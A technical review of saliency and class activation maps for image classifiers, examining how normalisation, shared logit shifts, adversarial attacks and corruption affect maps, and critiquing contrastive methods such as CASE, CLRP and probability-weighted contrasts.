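Most software rescales a map to run from 0 to 1 before drawing it, so a viewer rarely sees the totals. *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* describes the two usual methods. The first sets negative values to zero and divides by the maximum, and the second subtracts the minimum and divides by the range. Both remove the map's overall strength, and the second also removes anything that raises every cell equally. For example, the second method turns both (3, 1) and (2, 0), whose averages are 2 and 1, into (1, 0).

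A tie between two classes depends on these quantities. If a perturbation weakens class A's map by 10% in every cell and leaves B's unchanged, B may overtake A, yet neither scaled map changes. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) describes the same problem for maps of different images, where the highest value in each map gets the same shade even if the magnitudes differ greatly. Its remedy is to use one scale for all the maps, based on the 99th percentile of all values so that a few extreme pixels do not determine it.

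A common scale can make differences in confidence visible. *Integrated feature analysis for deep learning interpretation and class activation maps* (2024) shows examples in which Grad-CAM maps with a common scale fade as the network's confidence falls, a trend missing from the maps of the other methods it compares. Eriksson and colleagues computed plain gradient maps for 145 classes on 1,000 random ImageNet images and found that the maps' length, a measure of their overall strength, tended to rise with the logit. This is an observed trend, not an exact relation like the totals above.

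### Different maps with the same probabilities

A common scale does not solve every problem, because part of a logit map may have no bearing on the label at all. An input that raises every logit equally cannot affect the probabilities, as Shrikumar and colleagues noted. Srinivas and Fleuret turn this into a general argument. Take any function $g$ of the image and add it to all the logits:

$$\tilde z_c(x) = z_c(x) + g(x), \qquad \nabla \tilde z_c(x) = \nabla z_c(x) + \nabla g(x).$$

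In the softmax formula, the numerator and every term of the denominator gain the same factor $e^{g(x)}$, which cancels. The new network therefore gives the same probabilities, labels and margins as the old one on every image. But every logit-gradient map changes by $\nabla g(x)$, and since $g$ is arbitrary, the maps can show any pattern.

In the four-pixel classifier, adding ten times the third pixel to every logit changes the weights to (4, 1, 10, 0), (1, 4, 11, 0) and (0, 1, 12, 5). The third pixel is now the most important in all three maps. The perturbation sequence still produces the labels A, A, A, B, B, C with the same margins.

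Class activation maps can also change while the predicted probabilities stay the same. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) shows that adding a constant to one feature's weights for all classes leaves the probabilities unchanged but amplifies that feature in the map. *How to Probe* (2025) shows that different linear classifiers on top of a fixed network can give the same predictions and the same loss on every input but vastly different maps. The paper also tests training with binary cross-entropy, which scores each class separately and so penalises a shift that would raise the scores of the wrong classes.

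Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, demonstrated the effect on VGG19. They added up the activations in the top left corner of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10, and added the result to every logit. They did not retrain the network or alter any image. In a photograph with a football, the region highlighted by Grad-CAM maps computed from the "soccer ball" logit moved from the ball to the top left corner. For the class "maze", the original network's map highlighted lines on the grass, while the altered network's map highlighted the corner. The maps computed from probabilities did not change. Further training would not remove the added connection's effect, because the loss does not depend on it.

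The demonstration consists of a few pictures, and Grad-CAM's formula does not guarantee that the map will highlight the corner. Grad-CAM averages each gradient over all positions, so the change gives every feature grid the same extra weight. This adds a multiple of the sum of all grids to the map. The added term is strongest in the corner only if the total activation is strongest there, and it is the same for every class and has no connection with the output.

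Nobody adds such a function to an ordinary network on purpose, so the practical question is how large the shared part is after normal training. Srinivas and Fleuret ask why logit-gradient maps look meaningful when they could show anything. They suggest that the logits also act as a rough model of what images of each class look like, so the maps partly show what would make the image more typical of that class.

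To test this, they trained versions of an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. One version had an extra training term to strengthen the implicit image model, and another had a term to weaken it. They then deleted the pixels that the maps ranked as least important and measured the remaining accuracy. Maps from the strengthened version did better than those from the ordinary network, and maps from the weakened version did worst. The order was the same when they used each version's maps to choose which pixels to delete from the ordinary network's inputs. Classification accuracy does not explain this order, since the weakened version was more accurate (74.9%) than the strengthened one (72.2%). The experiment supports their explanation, but it does not measure how much of a given map is common to all classes.

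### Why differences between maps survive

Subtracting one class's gradient from another's removes the shared part:

$$\nabla \tilde z_A - \nabla \tilde z_B = (\nabla z_A + \nabla g) - (\nabla z_B + \nabla g) = \nabla z_A - \nabla z_B.$$

Since $z_A - z_B = \log(p_A / p_B)$, the contrast map is the gradient of $\log(p_A / p_B)$. Two networks that give the same probabilities throughout a small neighbourhood of an image therefore have the same contrast maps there, even if their logits differ. The shift also leaves maps of probabilities unchanged, because they are weighted sums of contrast maps.

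For signed gradient maps, the probabilities completely determine one part of a change in the displayed map, the switch from A to B on the original image, which is a contrast map. The other part, the movement of B's map, gains the extra term $\nabla g(x') - \nabla g(x)$, which the probabilities do not determine. A study could therefore find large movements in one network and small ones in another, even though the two give the same probabilities on every image.

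The subtraction must come before any absolute values or clipping. If a modified classifier subtracts twice the first pixel from every logit, the weights of A and B become (2, 1, 0, 0) and (−1, 4, 1, 0). Their difference is still (−3, 3, 1, 0). Taking absolute values first would give (−1, 3, 1, 0).

Setpal and Liu prove a corresponding result for HiResCAM. Adding any one matrix to all class maps leaves the probabilities unchanged, and it also leaves the differences between the maps unchanged. The totals of those differences determine the probabilities:

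$$p_A = \frac{1}{\sum_k \exp\!\Big(-\sum_{i,j} \big(M^A_{ij} - M^k_{ij}\big)\Big)}.$$

Their result covers only changes that all classes share. Moving one unit of A's map from one cell to another, while leaving B's map unchanged, preserves the totals and the probabilities but alters the contrast map. Networks with different internal layers could therefore produce identical probabilities but place A's advantage over B in different parts of the image. Contrast maps of pixel gradients cannot differ in this way, because the network's outputs for nearby images determine their value at every pixel.

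## What saliency maps show before and after a label change

Much of the evidence on how class maps differ before and after a label change consists of pictures rather than measurements. That evidence includes the study by Kotyan and Vargas, which compared maps for a fixed class, either the true class or the wrong class that replaced it.

### Maps for the true and the wrong class

Kotyan and Vargas attacked a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with PGD and with the pixel attack, which alters a few pixels strongly. The pixel attack tries many candidate pixels and keeps those that most lower the correct class's score, without using gradients. For each attack, they drew guided-backpropagation maps and Grad-CAM maps of the last convolutional layer.

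The table summarises their descriptions. The true-class and wrong-class columns each compare that class's maps on the original and attacked images. The last column compares the displayed maps, which are for the true class on the original image and the wrong class on the attacked one.

| Attack and method | True class's map | Wrong class's map | Displayed map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel attack, guided backpropagation | hardly changes | shifts to the altered pixels | shifts to the altered pixels |
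| Pixel attack, Grad-CAM | hardly changes | shifts towards or away from the altered pixels | shifts towards or away from the altered pixels |
| PGD, guided backpropagation | becomes diffuse | becomes diffuse | becomes diffuse |
| PGD, Grad-CAM | strongly distorted | comes to resemble the true class's original map | stays in the same region |

Under PGD, the displayed Grad-CAM map stays in place although the maps of both classes change. When the label changes, the display switches from the true class's map to the wrong class's map, but the attack has also moved the wrong class's map so that it looks like the true class's map on the original image. Someone who saw only the displayed maps would think that the attack had not changed the evidence.

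The saliency maps are not enough to establish that, under the pixel attack, the wrong class gained evidence while the true class kept its own. The true class's score can fall a long way without any visible change in the shape of its map, and the paper gives no logits.

Kotyan and Vargas also noticed that one class's Grad-CAM map sometimes shifts away from an altered pixel while another class's map concentrates on it. They take this as a sign that the network has learned complementary features. A simpler explanation is that their formulas use probabilities instead of logits, which makes the maps of the two leading classes nearly opposite regardless of which features the network has learned.

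These findings are based on a few figures, which show three pixel-attacked images and two PGD-attacked images per comparison. The paper reports no similarity scores and does not give the PGD budget. Kotyan and Vargas left the maps of other classes for future work, so their figures would not show the map of a class that ranked first only briefly during an attack, as 4 did in the attack on a handwritten 1.

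### The conflicting saliency hypothesis

The figures were meant to test the conflicting saliency hypothesis, which Vargas and Su (2019) proposed in *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*. The hypothesis is that adversarial images disturb a network's saliency maps enough to change the label, much as a magician draws the audience's eyes to the wrong hand.

The idea came from propagation maps, which show how a perturbation spreads through a network. At each layer, a propagation map subtracts the activations for the attacked image from those for the original and keeps the largest difference at each position. In one successful attack on a ResNet, changing a single pixel strongly affected more than a quarter of the positions in the last layer.

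Perturbations from failed attacks spread in much the same way. Of 1,000 attacks, 318 changed the label and 682 did not, and the average change in activations did not distinguish the two groups. In one failed attack, the perturbation spread strongly to the last layer, but the network's confidence fell only from 100% to 99%. The position of the altered pixel mattered more. When Vargas and Su moved successful attacks on the ResNet to a neighbouring pixel, 31% still worked, compared with 3% at a random pixel.

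Vargas and Su left open how propagation maps relate to saliency maps. Kotyan and Vargas's figures do not show that disturbed maps cause label changes, although Kotyan and Vargas regard them as support for the hypothesis. The figures include only successful attacks. Readers would also need maps from failed attacks of the same size to tell whether the maps change only when the label does or under any attack. The hypothesis also fits very different results, since the true class's map hardly changes under the pixel attack but is strongly distorted under PGD.

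A more basic problem is that software derives a gradient map from the network separately from the label, so a perturbation can change both without one change causing the other. Either can also change alone, as the four-pixel classifier and Lerma and Lucas's altered VGG19 showed. Class activation maps are more closely tied to how the network computes the label, but the label still depends on the maps' averages, not on where the highlighted region lies.

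To test whether changes in saliency maps cause label changes, researchers would have to change the maps and observe the labels. The AR2 method of Zhang and colleagues comes close, as it trains a network to produce similar class activation maps for clean and corrupted images. But this training also changes the network's features, so an improvement in robustness would not show that the maps were responsible.

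### When the displayed maps look the same

A saliency map can also look much the same after the label changes. In *Understanding Misclassifications by Attributes*, Gulshad, Akata and colleagues (2019) show a photograph of a red-winged blackbird for which the maps before and after a successful attack look quite similar. A saliency map shows where the evidence is but not what it consists of, so it can highlight the same part of a bird for either of two species.

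Gulshad and colleagues therefore used the network's features to predict named attributes. In this example, the value for "orange wing" falls and the value for "red head" rises, which fits the new label, red-faced cormorant. These attributes describe the change better than the maps do, but they come from an additional classifier, not from the computation that produced the wrong label.

Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks*, also found that several saliency methods produced maps for the predicted class that looked the same before and after three kinds of attack on ImageNet photographs. For guided backpropagation, they traced part of this similarity to how software scales maps for display.

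They fine-tuned a VGG16 network on PASCAL VOC2012, a dataset of photographs that can contain several labelled objects. For each photograph with more than one label, they computed a map for every class present and compared the maps in pairs. They first reduced each map to two values, zero and non-zero, and found that the two maps agreed on almost every pixel. They then compared the average values $a_k$ and $a_m$ of the unscaled maps:

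$$\text{Avg-Diff} = \frac{|a_k - a_m|}{\max(a_k, a_m)}.$$

The results ranged from 0 to 0.8. At 0.8, one map is five times as strong as the other, but this difference disappears when software scales each map separately.

Gu and Tresp conclude that the maps do contain information about the class. Their measurement shows a difference in strength, but not necessarily in location. The maps (4, 2, 0) and (2, 1, 0), for example, have an Avg-Diff of 0.5 but exactly the same pattern. To reveal differences in pattern, Gu and Tresp divide each colour channel of a map $s^k$ by its sum, subtract the other class's map, and keep the positive values:

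$$D^k = \max\Big(0,\; \frac{s^k}{\sum_i s^k_i} - \frac{s^m}{\sum_i s^m_i}\Big).$$

For the two maps above, $D^k$ is zero everywhere. If the second map were (1, 2, 0), $D^k$ would be (0.33, 0, 0), which picks out the first pixel. The result is a kind of contrast map, but dividing by the sums removes the difference in strength between the original maps. The gap between two logits depends on strength as well as pattern, so these maps cannot fully explain why one class outranks another, although Gu and Tresp claim they do.

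In one of their examples, a photograph of a vulture, the enhanced map highlights the head after a failed attack and the wings after a successful one, which changes the label to "kite". Including failed attacks is an advantage over Kotyan and Vargas's study. However, the map after the failed attack is for the vulture class, and the other is for the kite class. A kite map of the original photograph might also highlight the wings, in which case the difference would come from the switch between classes and not from the attack.

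Gu and Tresp also altered the pixels of attacked images in the order each map ranked them. The network recovered more of its accuracy with their enhanced maps than with the other maps, which suggests that the enhanced maps were better at finding the pixels on which the wrong label depended.

### Maps under increasing corruption

Studies of natural distortion measure changes in maps more often, but they do not always state which class the maps are for. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kanamugire and Djoumessi (2026) tested networks that label blood cells as healthy or infected with malaria. They applied Gaussian noise, salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white pixels) and blur, each at six strengths, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the Grad-CAM maps of the clean and corrupted images.

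The correlation stayed above 0.9 under mild corruption and fell as the corruption increased. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.05, the map still highlighted the same region, though more weakly and over a wider area. At 0.5, the highlighted region had moved substantially. Blur changed the maps less than noise did, probably because it preserves the coarse shape of the parasite. EfficientNet-B0, a network designed to need little computation, had the lowest correlations overall.

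Label changes may account for some of this decline. Under the strongest Gaussian noise, EfficientNet's accuracy fell to about 50% on images it had originally classified correctly, so about half the labels had switched to the other of the two classes. Kanamugire and Djoumessi describe Grad-CAM as a map for the predicted class. If they used the new prediction for each corrupted image, about half the comparisons at this noise level were between maps for different classes.

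In *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026) discard every pair of images with different labels. They call a comparison of saliency maps across a changed label ill-posed, because it mixes the instability of the map with a change in the decision. Discarding these pairs makes sense for measuring stability under a constant label, but it leaves no way to study how maps differ when the label changes. Comparing maps for a fixed class solves the same problem and keeps these pairs.

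Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar report that up to 99% of pairs would otherwise involve a changed label, but their figures are inconsistent. They report that an average of 63.3% of labels stay unchanged on ImageNet across five distortions. The highest rates of unchanged labels they list for any network and dataset are 88.1% for rotation, 0.6% for translation, 9.0% for brightness, 94.4% for noise and 11.7% for JPEG compression. These maximums average only 40.8%, so the ImageNet average cannot be 63.3%.

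*ANROT-HELANet* (2025), a paper on classifiers that learn new classes from a few examples, shows Grad-CAM maps under increasingly strong noise and attacks. Most maps highlighted the same region with Gaussian noise of 0.05 to 0.10 but shifted clearly from 0.15 up. Under attacks with budgets of 0.05 to 0.15, the region mostly stayed in place while accuracy fell. These are visual judgements of selected images, but they agree with Kotyan and Vargas's PGD figures, where the displayed Grad-CAM map stays in place despite the wrong label.

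### Comparing maps at each distortion level

NRTK, the Natural Robustness Toolkit, is a library that distorts images in controlled steps. One of its tutorials uses NRTK with XAITK, a library of saliency methods, to draw maps for the true class and the predicted class at each step. The tutorial uses satellite images in ten land-use classes and a small ConvNeXt network. The saliency method, RISE, hides random parts of the image and estimates each region's importance from how the class's score changes.

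For one image, the tutorial compares the true class's saliency map with the predicted class's map at each distortion level, using two measures. The first is the sum of squared differences, which is 0 when the maps are identical, and the second is the correlation, which is 1 when they have the same pattern.

| Blur kernel (pixels) | Difference | Correlation | Salt noise | Difference | Correlation |
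|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.078 | 0.919 | 0 | 0.078 | 0.919 |
| 5 | 0.188 | 0.934 | 0.05 | 0.420 | 0.835 |
| 11 | 0.196 | 0.956 | 0.10 | 0.392 | 0.852 |
| 15 | 0.264 | 0.953 | 0.15 | 0.360 | 0.844 |
| 21 | 0.288 | 0.949 | 0.20 | 0.373 | 0.854 |

A kernel of 1 pixel or a noise level of 0 leaves the image unchanged. If the network had labelled this image correctly, the two maps would have a difference of 0 and a correlation of 1. The values in the first row are different, which suggests that the label was wrong before any perturbation.

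Light and moderate blur gave the image one of two vegetation labels, annual crops or herbaceous vegetation, and strong blur changed the label to "SeaLake". The saliency maps of the true and predicted classes have a correlation of at least 0.919 at every level of blur, so the location of the highlighted region hardly explains why one class scores higher than the other. This weakens the tutorial's explanation that the image got vegetation labels because the map highlights the greener area.

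The difference between the maps grows with blur, but their correlation does not fall, so the maps could be changing in strength. If the tutorial uses the same formula as an earlier NRTK notebook, a map 1.7 times as strong as another with an identical pattern would differ from it by 0.288.

That notebook, NRTK's *Exploring the Effects of Perturbations on Saliency Map Generation*, instead follows the true class's map as blur increases. It uses two CIFAR-10 images and a vision transformer, and measures importance by covering small squares of the image with grey. For a ship, the correlation with the clean image's map was 0.50, 0.36 and 0.05 at blur sizes of 3, 5 and 7 pixels. For a cat, it was −0.09, −0.01 and −0.07, so even the lightest blur removed any resemblance. These blurs are severe for images only 32 pixels wide. For both images, the squared difference between the maps is smaller at 5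 pixels than at 3, which contradicts the notebook's statement that this measure confirms a steady decline in similarity.

### A grid of steps and classes

None of these studies tracks the saliency maps of three or more successive top classes through a sequence. The satellite image example comes closest, but the tutorial shows only two maps at each level, so a wrong class's map appears only while that class is the top prediction.

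To follow every class that leads at some step, a study would need a grid of maps with a row for each image $x_0, \dots, x_T$ and a column for each of these classes. The cell in row $t$ and column $c$ holds the class map $M^c(x_t)$. Each column shows how one class's map changes across the images, and each row shows how the classes' maps differ on the same image. The displayed map comes from one column until the label changes, then from another.

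The next table does this for the four-pixel classifier, using gradient-times-input maps. Each class column gives the cosine similarity between that class's map and its map at step 0. The last column compares the displayed map with the one displayed at step 0.

| Step | Top class | A | B | C | Displayed map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
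| 2 | A | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 3 | B | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.34 |
| 4 | B | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.28 |
| 5 | C | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.04 |

Every class map keeps a similarity of at least 0.93, but the displayed map ends up looking almost nothing like the original. Researchers who recorded only the displayed maps would report that the evidence had changed dramatically.

For a sequence of 31 images and five classes, the grid requires 155 maps instead of 31. Researchers can choose the classes only after running the whole sequence, because they don't know the later labels until then. They should include a class whose score never comes close to the highest, to show how much distortion alone changes a map. Smaller steps around each label change would make it easier to separate the switch from gradual movement. Researchers should also publish the logits and the unscaled, signed maps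 so readers can calculate contrast maps and check which class gained on which.

Stronger distortion tends to change both saliency maps and labels, so the two changes will be correlated even if they have no direct connection. *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie* (2026) measures how far corruption shifts a network's internal values, which raises a similar problem. At each fixed severity, the correlation between this shift and the error rate was still 0.59 to 0.71 across fifteen kinds of corruption. A saliency study could likewise compare images whose labels changed with images whose labels did not, at the same distortion strength.

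The result also depends on the similarity measure. *Assessing the Noise Robustness of Class Activation Maps* (2025) divides each image into segments and compares their order of importance using rank-biased overlap, which gives the top ranks more weight. In one of its examples, the order changes considerably but the average pixel difference does not reflect this, while in another the pixel difference is large even though the order hardly changes. Reporting both kinds of measure would show whether a class map has changed its pattern or only its strength.

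Even a map that stays the same down a whole column may highlight the wrong pixels. *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026) tests eight ways of turning malware files into images for a classifier. Ranking the image types by how stable their Grad-CAM maps were under noise gave nearly the reverse order of ranking them by how well the maps identified regions that mattered to the prediction. The type that ranked first for identifying these regions ranked seventh for stability. A grid study would therefore also need to delete or alter the highlighted pixels at several steps and check whether the class's logit falls.

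## Whether saliency maps tell competing classes apart

The saliency map sometimes hardly changes when the label does, as in Kotyan and Vargas's Grad-CAM figures for PGD. The classifier may have used the same pixels for both classes, or the saliency method may produce much the same map for any class. In the second case, the similarity is not evidence about the classifier. Researchers can check for this by computing maps for several classes on one unperturbed image.

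### Why a method can ignore the class

Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, ran this check on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts from a class's logit and passes it back layer by layer, dividing it among the units that contributed. Under one common rule, a unit with value $x_i$ receives

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w^+_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w^+_{i'j}}\, R_j,$$

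where $R_j$ is the relevance of unit $j$ in the layer above, and $w^+_{ij}$ is the weight between the two units if it is positive and zero otherwise.

On AlexNet, VGG16 and GoogLeNet, the maps for the top three classes were almost identical, and so was a map for ten classes drawn at random from the top hundred. Gu and colleagues attribute this to relevance reaching only units that were active on the forward pass and, in max-pooling layers, only the position that held the largest value. The image determines these units and positions, so they are the same for every class.

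This explains why the maps have the same non-zero pixels, but not why their values are similar. The maps (9, 1) and (1, 9), for example, have the same non-zero pixels but very different values. The values are probably similar because every layer redistributes relevance in positive shares, and this repeated averaging gradually evens out differences between the classes.

### The CASE diagnostic

Grad-CAM can separate a dog from a cat in one photograph. Williamson, Dwyer and Ji (2025), in *CASE*, tested whether Grad-CAM and four related methods also separate the top two classes in ordinary images. The methods differ in how they weight the feature grids. Grad-CAM++ emphasises positive gradients, and LayerCAM weights each cell separately. AblationCAM sets a grid to zero and measures how far the class score falls. ScoreCAM uses each grid as a mask over the image and measures the resulting score.

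For each network and dataset, they sampled 1,000 validation images and kept those with correct labels. They computed one map for the top class and one for the runner-up, and measured the maps' top-$k$ overlap for the most important 5% of pixels. Two random maps would share about 5% of these pixels. They then used a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which takes into account how far each image's overlap lies above or below 50%, to test the hypothesis that the median overlap is at least 50%. A p-value below 0.05 counted as evidence that the method distinguishes the classes.

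| Method | ConvNeXt-Large | DenseNet-201 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.87 | <0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.018 | <0.0001 | 1 | <0.0001 |
| LayerCAM | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| AblationCAM | 1 | <0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| ScoreCAM | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | 1 |
| CASE | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 |

Because the test is one-sided, a p-value of 1 in these ImageNet results means that the overlaps were mostly above 50%, not just that the test found no difference. CASE, the method Williamson and colleagues propose, passes on every network. The five existing methods pass in 10 of 20 cases, five of them on DenseNet.

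The DenseNet result depends on the layer used. Williamson and colleagues used the last convolutional layer, where on average fewer than 20 feature grids per class were active. They suggest that such sparse features help separate the classes. When they used the final normalisation layer instead, where about 1,050 grids were typically active, ScoreCAM was the only existing method that still passed. The last convolution in DenseNet-201 produces only 32 of the 1,920 grids that feed the final linear layer, so a map based on it omits most of the evidence for both classes, which may be a simpler explanation.

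The second dataset, CIFAR-100, adds little evidence. Williamson and colleagues retrained DenseNet on it with five random seeds, and every method passed each time, but they give no results on it for the other networks.

A method can also get a small p-value when its maps overlap substantially. With hundreds of images, a method with a median overlap of 45% could easily pass the test, although that is nine times the overlap expected from random maps. In the paper's histograms, the overlaps for most methods are largely above 50% on VGG and often near or above 50% on ResNet. A method that produced random maps would also pass easily. Williamson and colleagues describe ScoreCAM's maps in their ResNet examples as often identical or absent, yet ScoreCAM passes the test on ResNet.

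The diagnostic is useful for studying label changes because it estimates how much the displayed map would change if the runner-up became the top class while the image stayed the same. But the sample includes images on which the runner-up had almost no chance of becoming the top class. The overlap could differ for images with small margins, where label flips are likely.

### When a high overlap is no fault

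A classifier might distinguish two breeds of dog by the shape of the muzzle. Correct maps for both breeds would highlight the muzzle, and their overlap could approach 100%. Williamson and colleagues accept that maps for a terrier and a poodle should differ less than maps for an aeroplane and a barbell, but they apply the same 50% threshold to every pair. Their examples include similar pairs, such as valley and cliff.

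Coarse maps make high overlaps more likely. ResNet-50's last feature grids are 7 by 7 cells for a standard input, so 5% of the image covers about two and a half cells. Two maps that peak in the same cell will share most of their top pixels even if they differ elsewhere.

The competing classes can also be different objects. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) gives an example in which a vision transformer assigns a probability of 0.47 to ice cream and 0.44 to chocolate sauce. The method searches for the smallest set of pixels sufficient for each class, and the two sets cover visibly different parts of the picture. If the two maps had coincided on an image like this one, the saliency method would more likely be at fault than if they had coincided for two breeds of dog.

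Whether overlap matters also depends on what the viewer wants to know. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes pointwise questions ("Why husky?") from contrastive ones ("Why husky and not shih-tzu?"). It also distinguishes questions about a class from questions about a group ("Why dog?"). A map that highlights the whole dog reasonably answers "Why husky?" but does not explain why the label changed from husky to shih-tzu.

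Elisha and colleagues also found that saliency methods scored better at separating groups of classes than at separating a class from the rest of its group. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM with a ResNet-50 scored 32.5 on the first task and 4.5 on the second. The two scores have different formulas, so the size of the gap means little, but its direction fits the idea that similar classes depend on shared features.

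### Removing what confused classes share

CASE tries to remove the evidence that a class shares with its usual competitors. It has four steps:

1. Count, on a validation set, how often the network confuses each pair of classes, and choose the three classes most often confused with the target.
2. Compute the gradient of each of these classes' scores with respect to the feature grids, and average the three gradients to get $\bar g$.
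3. Remove from the target's gradient $g$ the component that points along $\bar g$:

$$g^{\perp} = g - \frac{g \cdot \bar g}{\lVert \bar g \rVert_2^2}\, \bar g.$$

4. Multiply the feature grids by the remaining gradient, add them up, set negative values to zero and enlarge the result to the size of the image.

Suppose there are only two features. The target's gradient is (4, 2), and the average gradient of the confused classes is (2, 2). Their dot product is 12 and the squared length of (2, 2) is 8, so CASE subtracts 12/8 = 1.5 times (2, 2) from the target's gradient, which leaves (1, −1).

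Suppose an image has two cells, with feature values (5, 4) and (1, 3). Without the subtraction, the target's map is (28, 10). A competitor with gradient (2, 4) has the map (26, 14), which also peaks in the first cell. If the gradients of the competitor's confused classes also average (2, 2), CASE produces the maps (1, 0) for the target and (0, 2) for the competitor, which no longer overlap.

The example also shows a weakness of CASE, which gives the second feature a weight of −1 even though that feature does not help to separate the classes. The feature adds 2 to both the target's score and the average score of the confused classes. A simple difference of the gradients would be (2, 0), which gives the second feature no weight.

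Unlike that difference, CASE also depends on parts of the logits that don't affect the label. Adding twice the first feature to every logit keeps the probabilities the same but changes the gradients to (6, 2) and (4, 2). CASE then leaves (0.4, −0.8), and the target's map is zero in both cells.

CASE does well on the diagnostic partly by design, because it removes evidence that classes share and the diagnostic measures the pixels that their maps share. A separate test is therefore important. Williamson and colleagues deleted the most important pixels in each map and measured how much the top class's probability fell.

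| Network | CASE | Lowest of the other five | Highest of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Large | 0.2052 | 0.1686 (LayerCAM) | 0.2059 (ScoreCAM) |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.1163 | 0.1131 (Grad-CAM) | 0.1248 (LayerCAM, ScoreCAM) |
| ResNet-50 | 0.1411 | 0.1339 (AblationCAM) | 0.1405 (LayerCAM) |
| VGG-19 | 0.1317 | 0.1020 (Grad-CAM++) | 0.1539 (LayerCAM) |

CASE did not differ statistically significantly from the other methods on DenseNet or ResNet. It did significantly better than AblationCAM and LayerCAM on ConvNeXt, and significantly worse than LayerCAM and ScoreCAM on VGG. According to the paper's text, Grad-CAM++ also beat CASE on VGG, but the paper's table shows the opposite.

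Williamson and colleagues point out that deleting a region both classes depend on can lower confidence more than deleting the region that distinguishes them. The fall in one class's probability is therefore a poor test of a contrastive map. The change in the gap between the two classes would be more informative.

### Contrastive relevance and loss gradients

Gu and colleagues had earlier proposed contrastive layer-wise relevance propagation (CLRP). It computes the LRP map for the target class, then a second map that starts with the same total score divided equally among the other classes. It subtracts the second map from the first and keeps the positive values. A variant computes the second map by reversing the signs of the target class's weights in the last layer.

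In photographs showing both zebras and elephants, LRP highlighted both animals whichever class it started from, while both versions of CLRP highlighted only the animal that matched the class. Gu and colleagues also replaced a 9 by 9 pixel patch at each map's highest point with average values and measured how far the correct class's score fell. On VGG16, the score fell by 0.371 for LRP, 0.384 and 0.391 for the two versions of CLRP, and 0.448 for guided backpropagation. Replacing the patch chosen by guided backpropagation lowered the score most, although that method's maps barely depend on the class, so this test does not measure class sensitivity.

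Gu and colleagues acknowledge that CLRP's maps for similar classes remain similar, and label flips often occur between similar classes. With a thousand classes, the closest competitor receives only 1/999 of the subtracted score. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) describes a small example network in which the penalties from the other classes cancel the relevance of an important hidden unit, and CLRP then assigns the relevance to the wrong input.

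*Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that lets the user choose the competing class. To explain why a network chose class P rather than class Q, the method computes the cross-entropy loss with Q as the correct class, then uses the gradient of that loss to weight the feature grids, as in Grad-CAM. For an image of a spoonbill, the ordinary Grad-CAM map covers the body, while the map explaining why the network chose spoonbill rather than flamingo highlights the neck. The map explaining why it chose bull mastiff rather than boxer highlights the snout.

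This gradient adds up the contrasts between Q and every other class, each weighted by the other class's probability, as the formula in the section on attacks shows. The contrast with P dominates only if P has most of the probability outside Q. Suppose the probabilities are 0.62 for tabby cat, 0.37 for tiger cat and 0.01 for boxer dog. The map for "tabby rather than tiger cat" is then almost purely a contrast between those two classes, but the map for "tabby rather than boxer" also contains a large contrast between tiger cat and boxer.

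Most choices of Q produce the same map. Prabhushankar and colleagues computed all 999 contrasts for the bull mastiff, and most highlighted the dog's face, as the ordinary map does. If Q is the predicted class itself, the map highlights what keeps the network from being more confident, here a cat in the same picture. They give example pictures as evidence but no numerical test.

### Weighted contrasts and their reproduction

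Wang and Wang subtract the maps of all the other classes but give more weight to the likelier ones:

$$M^c_{\text{weighted}} = M^c - \sum_{k \neq c} \alpha_k M^k, \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j \neq c} e^{z_j}}.$$

For gradient maps, this contrast is proportional to the map of the class's probability, as shown in the theory section. The paper compares it with the mean contrast, which, like CLRP, weights all other classes equally, and the max contrast, which subtracts only the strongest competitor's map.

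Their main test used bird photographs for which the second most likely class had a probability above 0.1. They kept only the pixels with positive values in a class's Grad-CAM map, or only those with negative values, and blurred the rest. They then measured that class's share of the top two classes' combined probability. Eriksson and colleagues repeated the test, blurring the same number of pixels for both kinds of map.

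| Class and pixels kept | Share before | Logit map | Weighted map | Logit map, repeated | Weighted map, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top, positive | 0.71 | 0.752 | 0.845 | 0.747 | 0.858 |
| Top, negative | 0.71 | 0.440 | 0.248 | 0.428 | 0.271 |
| Second, positive | 0.29 | 0.406 | 0.776 | 0.461 | 0.759 |
| Second, negative | 0.29 | 0.418 | 0.137 | 0.402 | 0.199 |

Keeping only the pixels that the weighted map marks as positive for the second class raises that class's average share above 0.75, and it overtakes the first class in most images. The logit map does much worse, since even keeping the pixels it marks as negative for the second class increases that class's share.

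Eriksson and colleagues also confirmed the results of a second experiment. Changing pixels in the direction of the weighted or max contrast raised the class's probability and the network's accuracy, while using the logit or mean-contrast maps mainly raised the class's logit. The original equation for this experiment was wrong because its limits would have let a pixel take any value from 0 to 1. The budget was also misstated as 0.001 instead of 0.003.

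They could not reproduce the appearance of the heatmaps, which had much larger negative areas in their version. They criticise the original paper for omitting details of its training and drawing methods. They consider the numerical results unsurprising because the tests measure probabilities and the weighted maps start from probabilities. They also note that other researchers had already computed such maps.

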